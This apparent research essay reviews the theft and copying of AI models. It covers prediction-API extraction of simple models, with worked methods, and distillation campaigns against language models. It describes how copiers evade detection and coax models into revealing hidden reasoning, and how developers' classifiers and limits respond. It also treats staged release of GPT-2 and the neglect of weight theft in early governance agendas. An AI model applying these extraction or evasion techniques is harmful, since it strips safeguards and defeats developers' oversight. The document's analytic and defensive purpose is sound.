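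The Malicious Use report covers queries better than any other way of stealing a model, and the company could have limited them immediately. But when the report asks on page 91 whether such limits work, the question concerns attacks that reveal the training data rather than model theft.

Hardware that would help against intrusion did not exist yet. The remaining defenses were ordinary cybersecurity, which Brundage and colleagues endorse in general terms, and red teaming, if a company thought to test its own servers that way.

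The largest gap in the Malicious Use report is theft by insiders. An engineer who maintains the model may need permission to read the weights, so access restrictions alone won't prevent this kind of theft. One common-sense precaution is to require a second person to approve any large transfer, but the report proposes nothing similar.

### How extraction worked in 2016

On page 91, Brundage and colleagues list the effectiveness of model extraction as an open question. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues had already partly answered it in 2016. In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, they extracted models from Amazon and BigML, online services that let customers upload data, train a model and then pay for its predictions. They attacked only models they had trained in their own accounts, and told the affected services about the results in February 2016.

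The attacks worked so well because the services returned a precise confidence value with each label, such as an 88% probability that a person has a high income. Amazon used logistic regression, which computes a weighted sum *s = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b* and turns it into a probability, *p = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ)*. An attacker can reverse the second step with *s = ln(p/(1 − p))*, so an answer of 0.88 means that *s* is about 2. Each query then gives one linear equation in the *n* weights and *b*, and the attacker can solve for them with *n* + 1 queries.

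A model with more than two possible answers has a weighted sum for each one. One of the Amazon models recognised ten handwritten digits from 64 input values, so it had 10 × (64 + 1) = 650 unknown parameters. Tramèr and colleagues extracted it with 650 queries for about seven cents.

BigML used decision trees, which attackers need a different method to steal. A decision tree puts an input through a series of tests, such as whether its size is above 40, until it reaches a "leaf" with a label and a confidence value. If most leaves have different confidence values, the value usually reveals which leaf the input has reached. The attacker changes one feature at a time and checks whether the leaf changes. If size 0 and size 100 lead to different leaves, the attacker tries 50, then 25 or 75, and soon finds the threshold.

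| Service | What the model predicted | Queries | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Handwritten digits | 650 | 70 seconds |
| Amazon | Income | 1,485 | 149 seconds |
| BigML | Credit risk | 1,150 | 631 seconds |
| BigML | Answers to a survey about steak | 4,013 | 2,088 seconds |

All four copies agreed with the originals on every input the researchers tested. The researchers also copied a small neural network with 2,225 parameters on their own computers, and they needed 11,125 queries to make a copy that agreed with it more than 99.9% of the time. Some attacks still worked against the obvious defence of returning only the label, but they needed up to 100 times as many queries.

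Tramèr and colleagues suggest several reasons to steal a model this way. A customer might want to stop paying for predictions, a spammer might want to practise against a private copy of a spam filter, and an attacker might want to recover the training data. Earlier researchers had reconstructed recognisable faces from a face-recognition model's answers, using about 20,600 queries per face, or roughly 800,000 for the 40 people in the training set. Tramèr and colleagues extracted the model with 41,216 queries, then recovered all 40 faces from their copy without querying the original again.

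Brundage and colleagues do not cite the 2016 work. Their reference for extraction on page 90 is a 2017 paper by Bastani, Kim and Bastani, who extracted models to explain them. From the 2016 results, they could have written that extraction was cheap and exact for simple commercial models but uncertain for large ones. At five queries per parameter, a network with 50 million parameters would take 250 million queries, or about $25,000 at Amazon's price, and the equations might be impossible to solve at that size.

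However, an imitator doesn't need the exact parameters. *Attackers Can Do Better* (2025), a study of model stealing, cites a 2019 paper on stealing the "functionality" of models and a 2020 paper on extracting services built on BERT, an early language model from Google.

### Distillation attacks on language models

The same idea now works on some of the world's most capable models, and developers call it a distillation attack. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) explains that distillation means training a weaker model on the outputs of a stronger one. Developers routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. In an attack, a competitor collects the outputs without permission. The copy has its own weights and perhaps a different design, so the attack is extraction in the broad sense of building an imitation.

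Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, about as many queries as Tramèr and colleagues needed to copy a model that recognized handwritten digits. The 2018 idea of limiting queries looks weak against this, because a busy programmer could easily send that many from one account.

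In September 2026 the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI published a joint warning, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). The agencies named six companies, the three Anthropic had named plus Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI, and said that these had extracted billions of tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) since at least late 2024. According to the agencies, the companies spread their requests over several cloud providers and resellers so that no single provider would notice, and switched automatically to another route when blocked. The companies also shared premium subscriptions among teams of developers and checked the quality of the answers for signs of countermeasures.

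The most valuable material is the reasoning that a model writes before its final answer. Developers now often hide this reasoning. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes an operation, first visible in July 2026, to extract it. The operators manipulated their exchanges with the model to make it reproduce the reasoning, without breaking OpenAI's encryption or compromising a database. A company could therefore lose its model's hidden reasoning even if it protected the stored weights perfectly.

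Xu Chao's *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, reports Anthropic's test of how much a model's reasoning helps someone copy it. A model trained on the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing problems in real software, while one trained on only summaries of the reasoning scored 71.8%. Hiding the reasoning makes the copy worse, but a model that scores 71.8% is still useful for programming.

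Xu also describes Anthropic's defences. Customers with new accounts can no longer edit the record of a conversation with the newest models, as some copiers had done to try repeatedly to extract the reasoning. Automatic classifiers detect extraction attempts, such as a request to translate earlier reasoning into another language, and wrongly flag fewer than 0.1% of requests. Accounts that keep trying face tighter limits and are charged for blocked requests. Anthropic has also banned tens of thousands of accounts, some within two hours of an attack. The detector that Brundage and colleagues imagined on page 84 is now part of a commercial service.

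Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports early evidence that harvested data fell by around 90 to 99%. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) specifies that this figure counts reasoning tokens, so copiers may still collect plenty of ordinary answers. A company can also count only the extraction it recognises. Even the lower figure is a large improvement, but turning away distillers, who are customers, cost Anthropic what it called meaningful revenue, on trillions of tokens. Other developers have the same reason to do nothing, and copiers can move to whichever good model has the weakest defences.

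Anthropic argues that the danger goes beyond lost business, because copies are unlikely to keep the safeguards that stop people from using the original model to develop biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks. The argument is plausible, even though Anthropic has a commercial interest in making it, because whoever copies a model chooses which behaviour to train into the new one and has little reason to train it to refuse harmful requests. The 2018 report raises the same worry on page 90, that extraction could put the technology in the hands of bad actors.

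Some copying involves no suspicious queries. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, considers direct attacks fairly simple to stop but the purchase of other people's conversations much harder to prevent. ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026), a summary of an article in The Hacker News, lists buying transcripts from resellers among the methods that Anthropic found. The people who held those conversations may have been ordinary paying customers, whose queries would have shown no signs of extraction for a detector to catch.

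## Did the analogy with software flaws work for decisions about publishing AI research?

Query limits and hidden reasoning only help a developer that has not published its model. In Priority Research Area 2 of the Malicious Use report (pp. 54–55), Brundage and colleagues ask whether AI researchers, who published most of their work openly, should sometimes delay or abandon publication for security reasons. They take as their precedent the responsible disclosure of software flaws, which works best where a fix is possible. A year later, the language model GPT-2 became the first large test of whether responsible disclosure also works for AI.

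### Three alternatives to full publication

Pre-publication risk assessment means judging the possible harms of a research result before deciding how much of it to publish. Security researchers already did this when they published a proof of concept, which shows that a flaw is real, but withheld the working attack. For AI, Brundage and colleagues give the example of software that imitates a particular person's voice (p. 87), which both fraudsters and people who test a company's defences would want. Brundage and colleagues imagine an institution that holds such work back until safeguards exist, while the researchers keep the credit for being first. They also ask whether anyone can confidently predict which capabilities people will abuse (p. 89), and whether such assessments were premature in 2018.

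Central access was already a common way to sell image recognition, and Brundage and colleagues thought it could also help with security (pp. 89–90). The provider can set terms of use, limit speed, and put a small burden on each use. An old anti-spam proposal, for example, would have made computers do a small calculation for every email they sent, which spammers would notice but most people would not. These measures don't help much if people without access can build the same technology themselves. Brundage and colleagues list whether they can as an open question.

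The remaining idea was to share risky results only with trusted parties. In cybersecurity, companies tell each other about attacks through Information Sharing and Analysis Centers. An AI equivalent might give a tool for finding software flaws only to organisations that would use it to repair them. If the group decided that wider release was harmless, it would publish the tool. Brundage and colleagues leave open whether every AI result should go through such a stage and why organisations would take part. They suggest a shared computing cluster might be an incentive (p. 92).

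"The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence" cautiously proposes all three ideas, only as subjects for research. Openness lets researchers build on each other's work, and a footnote on page 55 warns against using misuse as an excuse for secrecy when the real motive is commercial. The report recommends that anyone who adopts new restrictions explain why in public, so that others can judge the reasons. Central access could also concentrate power further, which some participants in the Oxford workshop considered the biggest threat from AI (p. 90).

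### What OpenAI withheld in 2019

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model with 1.5 billion parameters trained to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages. Given an opening, it could continue fluently for a page or more, although it sometimes changed the subject abruptly or described fires burning under water. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI said it would not release the full model, the training code or the dataset. It published only a much smaller model, the code for generating text with it, and a technical paper. OpenAI said it feared that people would use the full model to write misleading news, impersonate others, and mass-produce abuse and spam.

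OpenAI called its limited release of GPT-2 "an experiment in responsible disclosure". Three of the announcement's seven authors (Brundage, Jack Clark and Dario Amodei) had also written the Malicious Use report, so unsurprisingly the term came from computer security. But it fits badly, because GPT-2 put everyone who reads online at risk. Nobody could warn them all in private, and they had no faulty code for an engineer to repair.

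In practice, OpenAI tried something closer to Priority Research Area 2. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes how OpenAI released GPT-2 in four stages over nine months, reassessing the risks before releasing each larger model. The last stage came on 5 November 2019 (Synced, *OpenAI Releases 1.5 Billion Parameter GPT-2 Model*, 2019).

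| 2019 | Largest model released | What came with it |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million parameters | Code for generating text and a technical paper |
| May | 355 million | Sample outputs from all four sizes and a simple detector |
| August | 774 million | A template for sharing agreements and a first report on the release |
| November | 1.5 billion | A better detector and the final report |

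Meanwhile, four universities and institutes studied the larger models under legal agreements, a form of sharing with trusted parties. OpenAI could also let a partner generate text through a secure interface without handing over the model, a small-scale form of central access. Partners had to report to OpenAI every four weeks and send it their papers 30 days before submitting them to a publisher, and OpenAI could block publication on safety grounds.

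This gave OpenAI a lot of control over the people who were supposed to examine its model. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, a 2021 report on large general-purpose models, proposes that a neutral "staged release board" decide who gets early access, so that auditors need not worry about losing it if they publish unflattering results. Zellers (2019), in *Why We Released Grover*, had suggested that a paper's reviewers could vote on whether to release a model.

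Many language researchers disliked OpenAI's decision and suspected a publicity stunt. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* defended the decision, arguing that AI research can only make sustainable progress if researchers consider misuse. In *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2*, Howard (2019) liked the delay because it gave people time to prepare. But he thought a foreign government that wanted to influence an election could easily pay to train its own model, while smaller organisations that might have built defences could not. He concluded that he didn't know whether OpenAI should release the model.

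### Outsiders rebuild GPT-2

Howard also estimated what a copy of GPT-2 would cost. OpenAI's previous model had needed eight graphics processors for a month, and GPT-2 had about ten times as many parameters, so he assumed 80 processors for a month. Renting ten eight-processor servers would cost about $5,300 each, or roughly $50,000 in total, and trial and error might double that. Someone willing to wait could buy eight processors instead and finish in ten months for around $20,000.

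His estimate was very good. In August 2019 two master's students at Brown University, who had never worked on language models, published a full-size copy of GPT-2. Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues estimated in *OpenGPT-2* that it cost about $50,000 in cloud computing. The students adapted the code of Grover, a similar model from the University of Washington, and rebuilt the dataset by collecting pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. Their model performed about as well as the original on most of the tests they ran. Anyone could download a model of this size more than two months before OpenAI released its own.

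Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Munich, had tried to replicate GPT-2 earlier. In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* he estimated that he had spent 200 hours and €600 to €800 of his own money, and he promised to publish the model on 1 July unless someone convinced him not to. After talking to other researchers, he kept it private. In his *Addendum* he admitted that the copy was much weaker than he had thought. Its perplexity on one standard test was 202, against 37 for GPT-2. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next word, so lower is better. Leahy had used at least as much hardware as OpenAI but did not know all of its training settings. OpenAI slowed him down by withholding those details, though he believed he had found the problems and that they were easy to fix.

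Google gave free computing to both projects, and Leahy recalled that it asked for no formal qualifications. So although a serious copy cost around $50,000, an enthusiastic student might pay very little of that.

Some teams followed OpenAI's example. The Grover team and the company Hugging Face both held back larger models for a while. By August OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and nobody had yet published the largest size. This is some evidence that a norm of caution was forming, but any group that disagreed could still publish a model of that size, and the students at Brown did so that same month.

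Training has since become so cheap that this kind of delay would be pointless for a model like GPT-2. Willison (2026) quotes the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who can now train a model that beats GPT-2's score on a set of 22 tests in about three hours on a single server, for about $73, compared with roughly $43,000 in 2019.

### What OpenAI concluded

In November OpenAI said that it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse". Researchers at Cornell University had asked readers to rate the credibility of news stories written by three versions of GPT-2 on a ten-point scale. The full model scored 6.91, the August model 6.72 and the May model 6.07. The August model was already public, so releasing the full one seemed to add little danger. But researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies found that some extra training on extremist writing was enough to make GPT-2 produce propaganda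 for four ideologies.

Solaiman and colleagues looked for misuse by watching public forums, including some with a history of spreading disinformation. They found a few people who talked about using GPT-2 for harm but seemed to lack the skill, and who had probably heard of it through news coverage of OpenAI's warning. This is weak evidence of safety, because the full model was not available for most of the period and, as Solaiman and colleagues acknowledge, state propagandists don't usually discuss their plans on public forums.

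Their report ends by recommending that AI developers find better ways to weigh the benefits of a release against its risks, build legal and technical systems that let outsiders help assess those risks, and talk to each other before they publish. The last recommendation reflects OpenAI's experience in February, when it did not know how soon other laboratories would have similar models.

Researchers who find a software flaw can wait to publish it until it is patched, but the risks of releasing an AI model have no equivalent fix. OpenAI had to decide for itself when to release the full version of GPT-2, and it did so after nine months because the added harm looked small and others could build a similar model anyway. The delay was useful for studying the danger but did not remove it.

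Theft barely comes up in OpenAI's public reasoning. The announcements of February, August and November all discuss the possibility that others would reproduce GPT-2, but none discusses the theft of the withheld weights. Solaiman and colleagues come closest, in one line saying that sharing models with more partners makes a premature release more likely, "accounting for hacks and leaks".

A model is more likely to be stolen when more partners hold it. Suppose each partner has a 2% chance of losing the model in a year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of *n* partners loses it is 1 − 0.98ⁿ, which is about 8% for four partners and 64% for fifty. The published summary of OpenAI's sharing agreement forbids partners to give the model to anyone else, but that doesn't prevent theft, and the summary has no term on how partners must store the model.

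Solaiman and colleagues divide malicious actors into three tiers, with state-sponsored groups at the top, and write that OpenAI could not devote significant resources to fighting that top tier. But they treat these groups as potential users of GPT-2 for propaganda, when the same groups are also the most likely to be able to break into a laboratory and steal a model.

### When publication helps defenders

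Dafoe had helped write the 2018 report that recommended learning from computer security. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020), however, he and Toby Shevlane warned AI researchers against borrowing too freely from that field. They pointed out that both sides of the GPT-2 debate had done so. OpenAI talked about responsible disclosure, while its critics said that secrecy never works and that defenders need to study the attack. One of the Brown students complained that OpenAI's delay was too long, because software researchers often wait only about a month before they publish.

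Shevlane and Dafoe argue that whether a publication helps attackers more than defenders depends partly on whether attackers would have got the knowledge anyway and whether they can use it. The people who gain most are in what they call a "Goldilocks zone", capable enough to apply the research but not to do it themselves. A state with its own AI laboratory would gain little from downloading GPT-2, and someone who can't run it would gain nothing, but a spammer who can program and can't afford to train a model would gain a lot.

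Defenders also gain only if they didn't already have the knowledge, someone works on a defence, the defence is effective, and it reaches the people who need it at a reasonable cost. Software meets these conditions well, which is why publishing a flaw after a short delay is usually sensible.

Publishing helps defenders less in other fields than it does in software. In 2003 a researcher with a background in computer security published a method for working out a building's master key from one ordinary key. The only complete remedy was to stop using master keys, and locksmiths called him irresponsible. Nuclear engineering is the extreme case, because a design for a uranium centrifuge helps a country build a bomb but does not help its neighbour build a shelter.

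The paper places AI somewhere between software and these harder cases. It tentatively argues that publishing AI research will, on balance, harm security in "a significant fraction of cases". It leaves out the other benefits of openness, such as economic growth and scientific progress, so it is not a general case for secrecy.

### A faulty website and a copied voice

Suppose a customer of an online shop notices that changing one digit in a web address brings up someone else's invoice. Any other customer could find this by accident, so keeping quiet won't protect the shop for long. The customer tells the shop, and a programmer adds a check that each invoice belongs to the person requesting it. Once the server runs the new code, every customer is protected without doing anything. The customer can then describe the flaw publicly, and other shops will look for the same mistake. This also helps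 attackers, because some of those shops will be slow to fix it, but it helps defenders more.

Shevlane and Dafoe describe a real case in which criminals telephoned a company using an artificial copy of its chief executive's voice. The criminals exploited people's habit of recognising each other by voice, which is useful and very old. If a research group found a way to copy anyone's voice from a ten-second recording, it could warn the telephone companies privately and wait a month or a year before publishing, but people would still be vulnerable to the same trick.

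One reply is that some habits are easy to change. A company can require its staff to ring back on a known number before they transfer money, which takes a few minutes and would stop most of these frauds. Shevlane and Dafoe accept that technical, institutional or behavioural solutions will often exist, but argue that they spread slowly. A bank can impose the ring-back rule on its employees within days, but nobody can impose it on every family that might get a fraudulent call.

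Automatic detection was the main argument for releasing text models, but to solve this problem a detector has to be extremely accurate when most messages are genuine. If 10,000 out of a million messages come from a machine, a detector that is right 95% of the time catches 9,500 of them and wrongly flags 49,500 messages by people. Only about one in six flagged messages is then from a machine. At 99.9% accuracy, about ten in eleven would be. In August 2019, OpenAI thought a working system would need at least 99.9% accuracy, while existing detectors reached the low to mid 90s.

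"Defending Against Neural Fake News", the paper that introduced Grover, argued, as others did, that defenders need the attacker's model to build good detectors. This was partly true, but OpenAI built its best detector for GPT-2 on RoBERTa, a different model that doesn't generate text, and trained it on examples of GPT-2's writing. OpenAI had published such examples in May, six months before the full weights. Defenders could therefore get much of the benefit without giving attackers the model, although a detector trained only on the original model's output does worse against a version with extra training. Attackers can also use a public detector to select the texts that it misses.

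Critics also argued that withholding research is futile if someone else will soon publish the same thing. Shevlane and Dafoe think researchers should ignore this and ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. That is a good way to choose a norm, because otherwise every laboratory can excuse publishing by saying that another will do it anyway, but it doesn't reliably predict what one delay will achieve. OpenAI could set an example by withholding GPT-2, but it could not stop students at Brown from publishing a replication.

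The analogy with software flaws was useful as a reason to delay publication and to tell some people before others. It was much less help in deciding when to end the delay, because many harms from AI will never be fully fixed.

### Withheld models can still leak

All three ideas in Priority Research Area 2 assume that the developer can protect what it doesn't publish. A model judged too risky to release is still on the developer's server, where it could be stolen. Central access keeps the weights from customers, but a thief who copies them can run the model without any terms of use or limits on speed. Sharing with trusted parties puts copies on more servers. Brundage and colleagues knew that attackers could steal trained models (p. 53) and that well-resourced spies could obtain restricted code (p. 59). But their questions about the three ideas cover recipients' information security, not how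 a developer should protect its own copy from theft.

Shevlane and Dafoe also leave out theft when they list three main ways in which attackers might get knowledge that a researcher does not publish. Attackers could discover it themselves, hear it from other attackers, or wait for another research group to publish it. Theft would fit their definition too, and it matters most for a model's weights, which they say are especially useful to people with little money.

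Leaving out theft did no harm in the case of GPT-2, because few people would steal a model that two students could make for $50,000. But withholding a model can only work if others can't easily make their own, and that difficulty makes theft more attractive.

In 2022 a leak cut a staged release short. According to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), Stability AI first let people use its image generator, Stable Diffusion, on hosted computers, and planned to release the weights later. The weights leaked after 12 days. Because Stability AI already meant to publish them, the leak only made them public sooner. OpenAI, by contrast, had said in August 2019 that bad news from a partner or signs of misuse could still change its plans for the largest GPT-2. A leak would have removed its option to withhold that model.

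Central access has grown into a broader theory of how to deploy AI. Shevlane (2022), in *Structured Access*, argues that developers should let people use AI systems at arm's length, preferably through the cloud, and prevent them from modifying or reverse engineering the system to get around restrictions. By 2024 the comparison with software had lost much of its appeal. *AI Safety Frameworks Should Include Procedures for Model Access Decisions* (2024) notes that key intuitions from open software had proved unsuitable for AI, and describes proposals for "hybrid" arrangements that open only some parts of a model.

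In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to their strongest models but keep the weights, while other developers let anyone download theirs. In November, Willison wrote about running one of these downloadable models, Qwen 3.8, on his laptop. It has 27 billion parameters, about 18 times as many as the model OpenAI held back in 2019.

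## What did the early research agendas ask about protecting AI research?

OpenAI held back GPT-2 because strangers might misuse it. Six months earlier, section 6.2 of Dafoe's agenda, "Control, Closing, and Securitization" (pp. 42–43), had given a different reason for keeping AI research private: rivals might catch up. Theft ought to matter a great deal to anyone with that worry, since a rival who steals a model catches up immediately, but none of the section's nine questions is about how a laboratory could prevent it.

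### The argument for keeping a lead

Companies already kept some AI research private in 2018, but this was mostly about applying existing techniques. Dafoe thought that basic research could close too if people came to see AI as catastrophically dangerous, or as a military or economic asset. He then argues, in one heavily hedged sentence, that AI leaders should "arguably" take steps to stop their capabilities from spreading. Written out in full, the argument goes like this:

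1. Companies or countries are likely to race each other to build advanced AI.
2. A close race is more dangerous than one in which the leader is far ahead.
3. The race becomes closer when the leader's capabilities spread.
4. Therefore, the leader should try to stop them from spreading.

He states the first two premises only as conditions and leaves out the third, presumably because it is obvious.

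Dafoe supports the second premise on page 43 by arguing that developers in a race gain a lot from being ahead, which puts pressure on them to deploy systems with too little caution. A developer with a two-year lead can spend a year on testing and still finish first, but one with a one-month lead can't. On page 32, Dafoe describes a pessimistic view that safety would not be a hard problem if developers had two years to work on it after building the system, but would be almost impossible otherwise. If that view is right, a large lead could prevent a disaster.

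However, he doesn't consider the second premise settled. On page 44 he asks whether it is a robust conclusion, and a footnote cites a 2004 economic model by Johannes Hörner in which a technology race is most intense when the competitors are far apart. The argument also depends on the leader using its two years to make the system safer. If it only makes the system more powerful, keeping the system from rivals does little for safety.

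### Nine questions about closing research

Dafoe's nine questions start with the different ways of fully or partly closing AI research, or assets such as computing power, and their pros and cons. He then asks when the state would and should get involved, what tools it could use to control AI companies, how likely it is to securitize AI research, and how that might happen. He also asks how companies would view the state's involvement and what part researchers would play. Finally, he asks whether there are lessons to learn from past attempts to close and control other technologies.

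These questions treat research as secret once a laboratory or government decides to close it. They leave out the possibility that someone might steal it, even though the Malicious Use report warned about espionage. The last question could easily have led to a discussion of theft. Soviet spies got hold of the atomic bomb's design, for example, even though the United States kept the project extremely secret. On page 44, Dafoe also asks whether a team could keep its lead "by closing off its research". A thorough answer would have to consider theft, but he doesn't raise it.

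This leaves a gap in the argument for keeping a lead. Suppose laboratory A is two years ahead of laboratory B and stops publishing so that it can test its system thoroughly. Three months later, B steals the weights. A has lost its lead but may not know it, and keeps testing for another 21 months while B deploys the same system untested. In this respect, secrecy with poor security is worse than openness, because if A had published everything, it would know that the race was close. Longer testing also gives thieves more time. If the weights have a 3% chance of being stolen each month, the chance of theft within two years is about 52%.

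A thief wouldn't need many computers to run a stolen system either. In his interview with 80,000 Hours, Dafoe said that training a system took millions of times as much computing power as running it, so whoever trained the first AI with general intelligence might be able to run ten million copies on the same machines. He gave this as a reason to expect sudden change. By the same arithmetic, a thief with a thousandth of the developer's computing power could run ten thousand copies.

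### Where else security comes up in Dafoe's agenda

Security, in one sense or another, also comes up in these places:

| Page | Topic | What is at risk |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | Poorly secured computing power that an "expansionist entity" could seize | Other people's computers |
| 28 | Self-driving cars that can withstand mass hacking by terrorists | Deployed systems |
| 29 | "Reliability and Security", which means that a system behaves as intended, even under attack | Deployed systems |
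| 33 | Ways of verifying a system that leak fewer technical secrets | The developer's methods |
| 40 | Whether companies patent AI innovations or keep them as trade secrets | Companies' methods |
| 40 | Fears that China uses its market power to extract technical skill from Western firms | Companies' know-how |
| 44 | How poorly secured computing power affects a race | Other people's computers |

The fears about China are fairly close to fears of theft, but using market power to get technology is different. A government might, for example, require foreign companies to share their technology before they can sell to its citizens. A company can refuse and lose those customers, whereas a victim of theft has no choice. The question about trade secrets is about whether companies keep them, not how well they guard them.

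The danger described on page 16 is that someone, or perhaps an AI system, takes over many badly protected computers and suddenly becomes much more capable. This theft of computing power would also help someone who had stolen a model, because they would need somewhere to run it.

On page 33, Dafoe asks whether developers could separate a machine's objectives from its capabilities, so that outsiders could check the objectives without learning how to build such a machine. The word "leak" there refers to what an inspector let in by the developer might learn, not to theft by an intruder.

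He returns to inspection on pages 45 to 47, where he discusses how rivals could avoid a race. He suggests that they are more likely to reach an agreement if everyone can quickly check compliance and if the "breakout time", roughly the time a cheat would need to gain a dangerous advantage, is long. Theft undermines both conditions. Suppose two states agree not to train any model above a certain size, and inspectors watch their data centres for large training runs. If one state steals a large model from a company in a third country, the inspectors have no training run to detect, and the breakout time is only the time it takes to copy the files.

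The most ambitious institution Dafoe considers is an international body that would develop advanced AI and hold a monopoly on it, like an "Atomic Development Authority". It would own the most valuable model weights in the world, and any government that distrusted it would have a reason to steal them. Dafoe writes that its designers would need to take great care to reassure powerful states and to ensure competence and good motives, but he does not mention guarding the models.

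### A reading list and a later agenda

Dafoe (p. 42) recommends *Syllabus*, a reading list on AI and international security that Zwetsloot (2018) compiled after running a two-week course at Yale on arms control and arms races. The list has no section or note on stolen models, espionage against AI laboratories or the laboratories' information security. On the first page, Zwetsloot lists some gaps, including international economic competition and domestic politics, but does not mention these topics. Cybersecurity appears as a field in which to study the balance between attack and defence (pp. 8–9) and as a comparison for AI (p. 18).

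Zwetsloot comes closest to discussing theft in a set of readings on how technologies and weapons spread between states (p. 14). His introduction to them complicates Dafoe's argument. If innovations spread quickly, he points out, states may have less incentive to invest in them, because they can't keep the advantage for long. But rapid spread may also make a race more competitive, because nobody can get far ahead. A leader that successfully guards its research therefore gets more time, but guarding it also makes winning more valuable, which could encourage everyone to race harder.

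The missing question does appear briefly in a later agenda. *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (Clifton, 2020) sets out research topics for the Center on Long-Term Risk, a group that wants to prevent destructive conflict between powerful AI systems. In section 2.4, Clifton says it would be useful to predict how technology will shift the balance between attack and defence. One of his examples, given in brackets, is whether leading AI developers "would be able to protect against cyberattacks". He does not mention stolen models or take the question any further, and the source he cites for it is a 2019 forum post that was mostly about careers.

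### An early case for guarding AI projects

That post, *Information security careers for GCR reduction* (Zabel and Muehlhauser, 2019), was the exception. It argued directly that people would try to steal advanced AI and that developers needed help to stop them. "GCR" stands for global catastrophic risk. Zabel and Muehlhauser worked for the Open Philanthropy Project, which funded work on such risks, but they were not speaking for it. They published the post in June 2019 on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website for people who want to do as much good as they can with their money and careers.

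They expected states and other attackers to launch increasingly sophisticated attacks on the leading AI projects. Unless highly skilled security teams stopped these attacks, two dangers would grow. A malicious or careless group could steal extremely powerful AI and be the first to deploy it. Theft could also destabilise a race, leading developers to rush to deploy their systems without enough time for safety research and checks.

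A footnote by Zabel and Muehlhauser supplies a step missing from Dafoe's argument. They suggest that even a developer too far ahead to worry about its competitors' own research will probably be more willing to invest in long safety checks if it is confident that nobody will steal the technology in the meantime. They called their general argument "a common view" among people who had studied the subject for several years, and thanked staff at OpenAI and Dafoe's institute in Oxford for feedback.

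According to the post, AI developers would need people who could work out who was likely to attack and how, decide which assets most needed protection, choose defences, and maintain and audit them. Zabel and Muehlhauser estimated demand at the time at about 3 to 15 such people, mostly in AI but also in work on biological risks. They thought it more likely than not that demand would exceed 25 within ten years, and plausible that it would exceed 75.

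In February 2018, the month the Malicious Use report came out, Open Philanthropy started looking for a full-time security expert to help the organisations it funded. Sixteen months later it still hadn't found one. Good candidates could earn six or seven figures elsewhere, often leading a large team, and this unusual job would do less for their careers. Open Philanthropy also knew too little about security to judge candidates easily, and was cautious about hiring someone who would learn the weak points of sensitive systems. Zabel and Muehlhauser therefore hoped that people who already cared about catastrophic risks would train in security, perhaps at Google or at an intelligence agency such as the NSA or GCHQ.

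One reader was convinced enough to apply for a six-month security placement inside Google. Others had doubts. One commenter, who had hired security consultants a couple of times, had found it no harder than other hiring and guessed that someone who could protect ordinary cloud servers might cost $200 an hour or more. At $200 an hour, a year of full-time work would cost about $400,000, which is expensive but possible for a large funder. One of the two authors replied that they wanted someone closer to a "security officer", who could plan for unfamiliar threats, including targeted attacks by states, and develop partly custom defences.

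Both were right, but about different kinds of thieves. A good consultant could have fixed many ordinary weaknesses, which would have helped a laboratory with no security staff a lot. But standard advice on cloud servers is not designed to stop an intelligence service determined to steal one particular file.

Another commenter doubted that junior government jobs were good training, because they offer less flexibility and mentoring, and warned that most start-ups don't value security. Someone replied that a security clearance might at least give access to classified knowledge about repelling state hackers. According to a further comment, many security professionals thought the community's worries about global catastrophe were wrong. If that view was typical, it would have made recruitment even harder.

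Ladish and Heim followed up the post in May 2022 with *Information security considerations for AI and the long term future*. Ladish had given feedback on the original, and by then he worked on Anthropic's security team. Information security became a standard career recommendation in April 2023, when 80,000 Hours published *Why we're adding information security to our list of priority career paths*.

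### The case against closing research

Security expertise can't settle whether a laboratory should keep its research secret. There are good reasons to share research, including safety. On page 33, Dafoe lists organisations that worked on AI safety in 2018, including university groups and a small independent institute as well as big companies. If the leading company stopped sharing its research, safety researchers elsewhere could no longer study its best systems or check its claims about them. Its rivals might also keep using dangerous methods because they hadn't heard of safer ones.

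On the same page he suggests protecting whistleblowers, which is harder in a secretive laboratory. Software that detects large file transfers can't distinguish an employee who wants to warn the public from one who wants to sell the files.

A country or company that leads in AI could even lose its lead by closing its research. In a footnote on page 22, Dafoe asks whether China could become the decisive leader in AI without becoming more scientifically open. The same question applies to a company that stops publishing, since its researchers get less outside criticism and ambitious scientists may prefer to work where they can publish.

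Closing research could also alarm rivals, so a leader that does it for fear of an arms race might help to start one. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Dafoe warned that an arms race can start just because each side believes that the other thinks one is under way. His example was Vladimir Putin's remark that "whoever leads in AI will rule the world", which journalists and security experts everywhere took very seriously. Putin had said it off the cuff to students while discussing their science projects, and had added that Russia would share its AI with the world. If a remark like that can alarm people, a leading laboratory suddenly ending publication would surely alarm them more. Clifton raises a similar concern when he asks how policymakers could concentrate AI capabilities in fewer hands, if that turned out to be desirable, "without severe downsides" such as contributing to an arms race.

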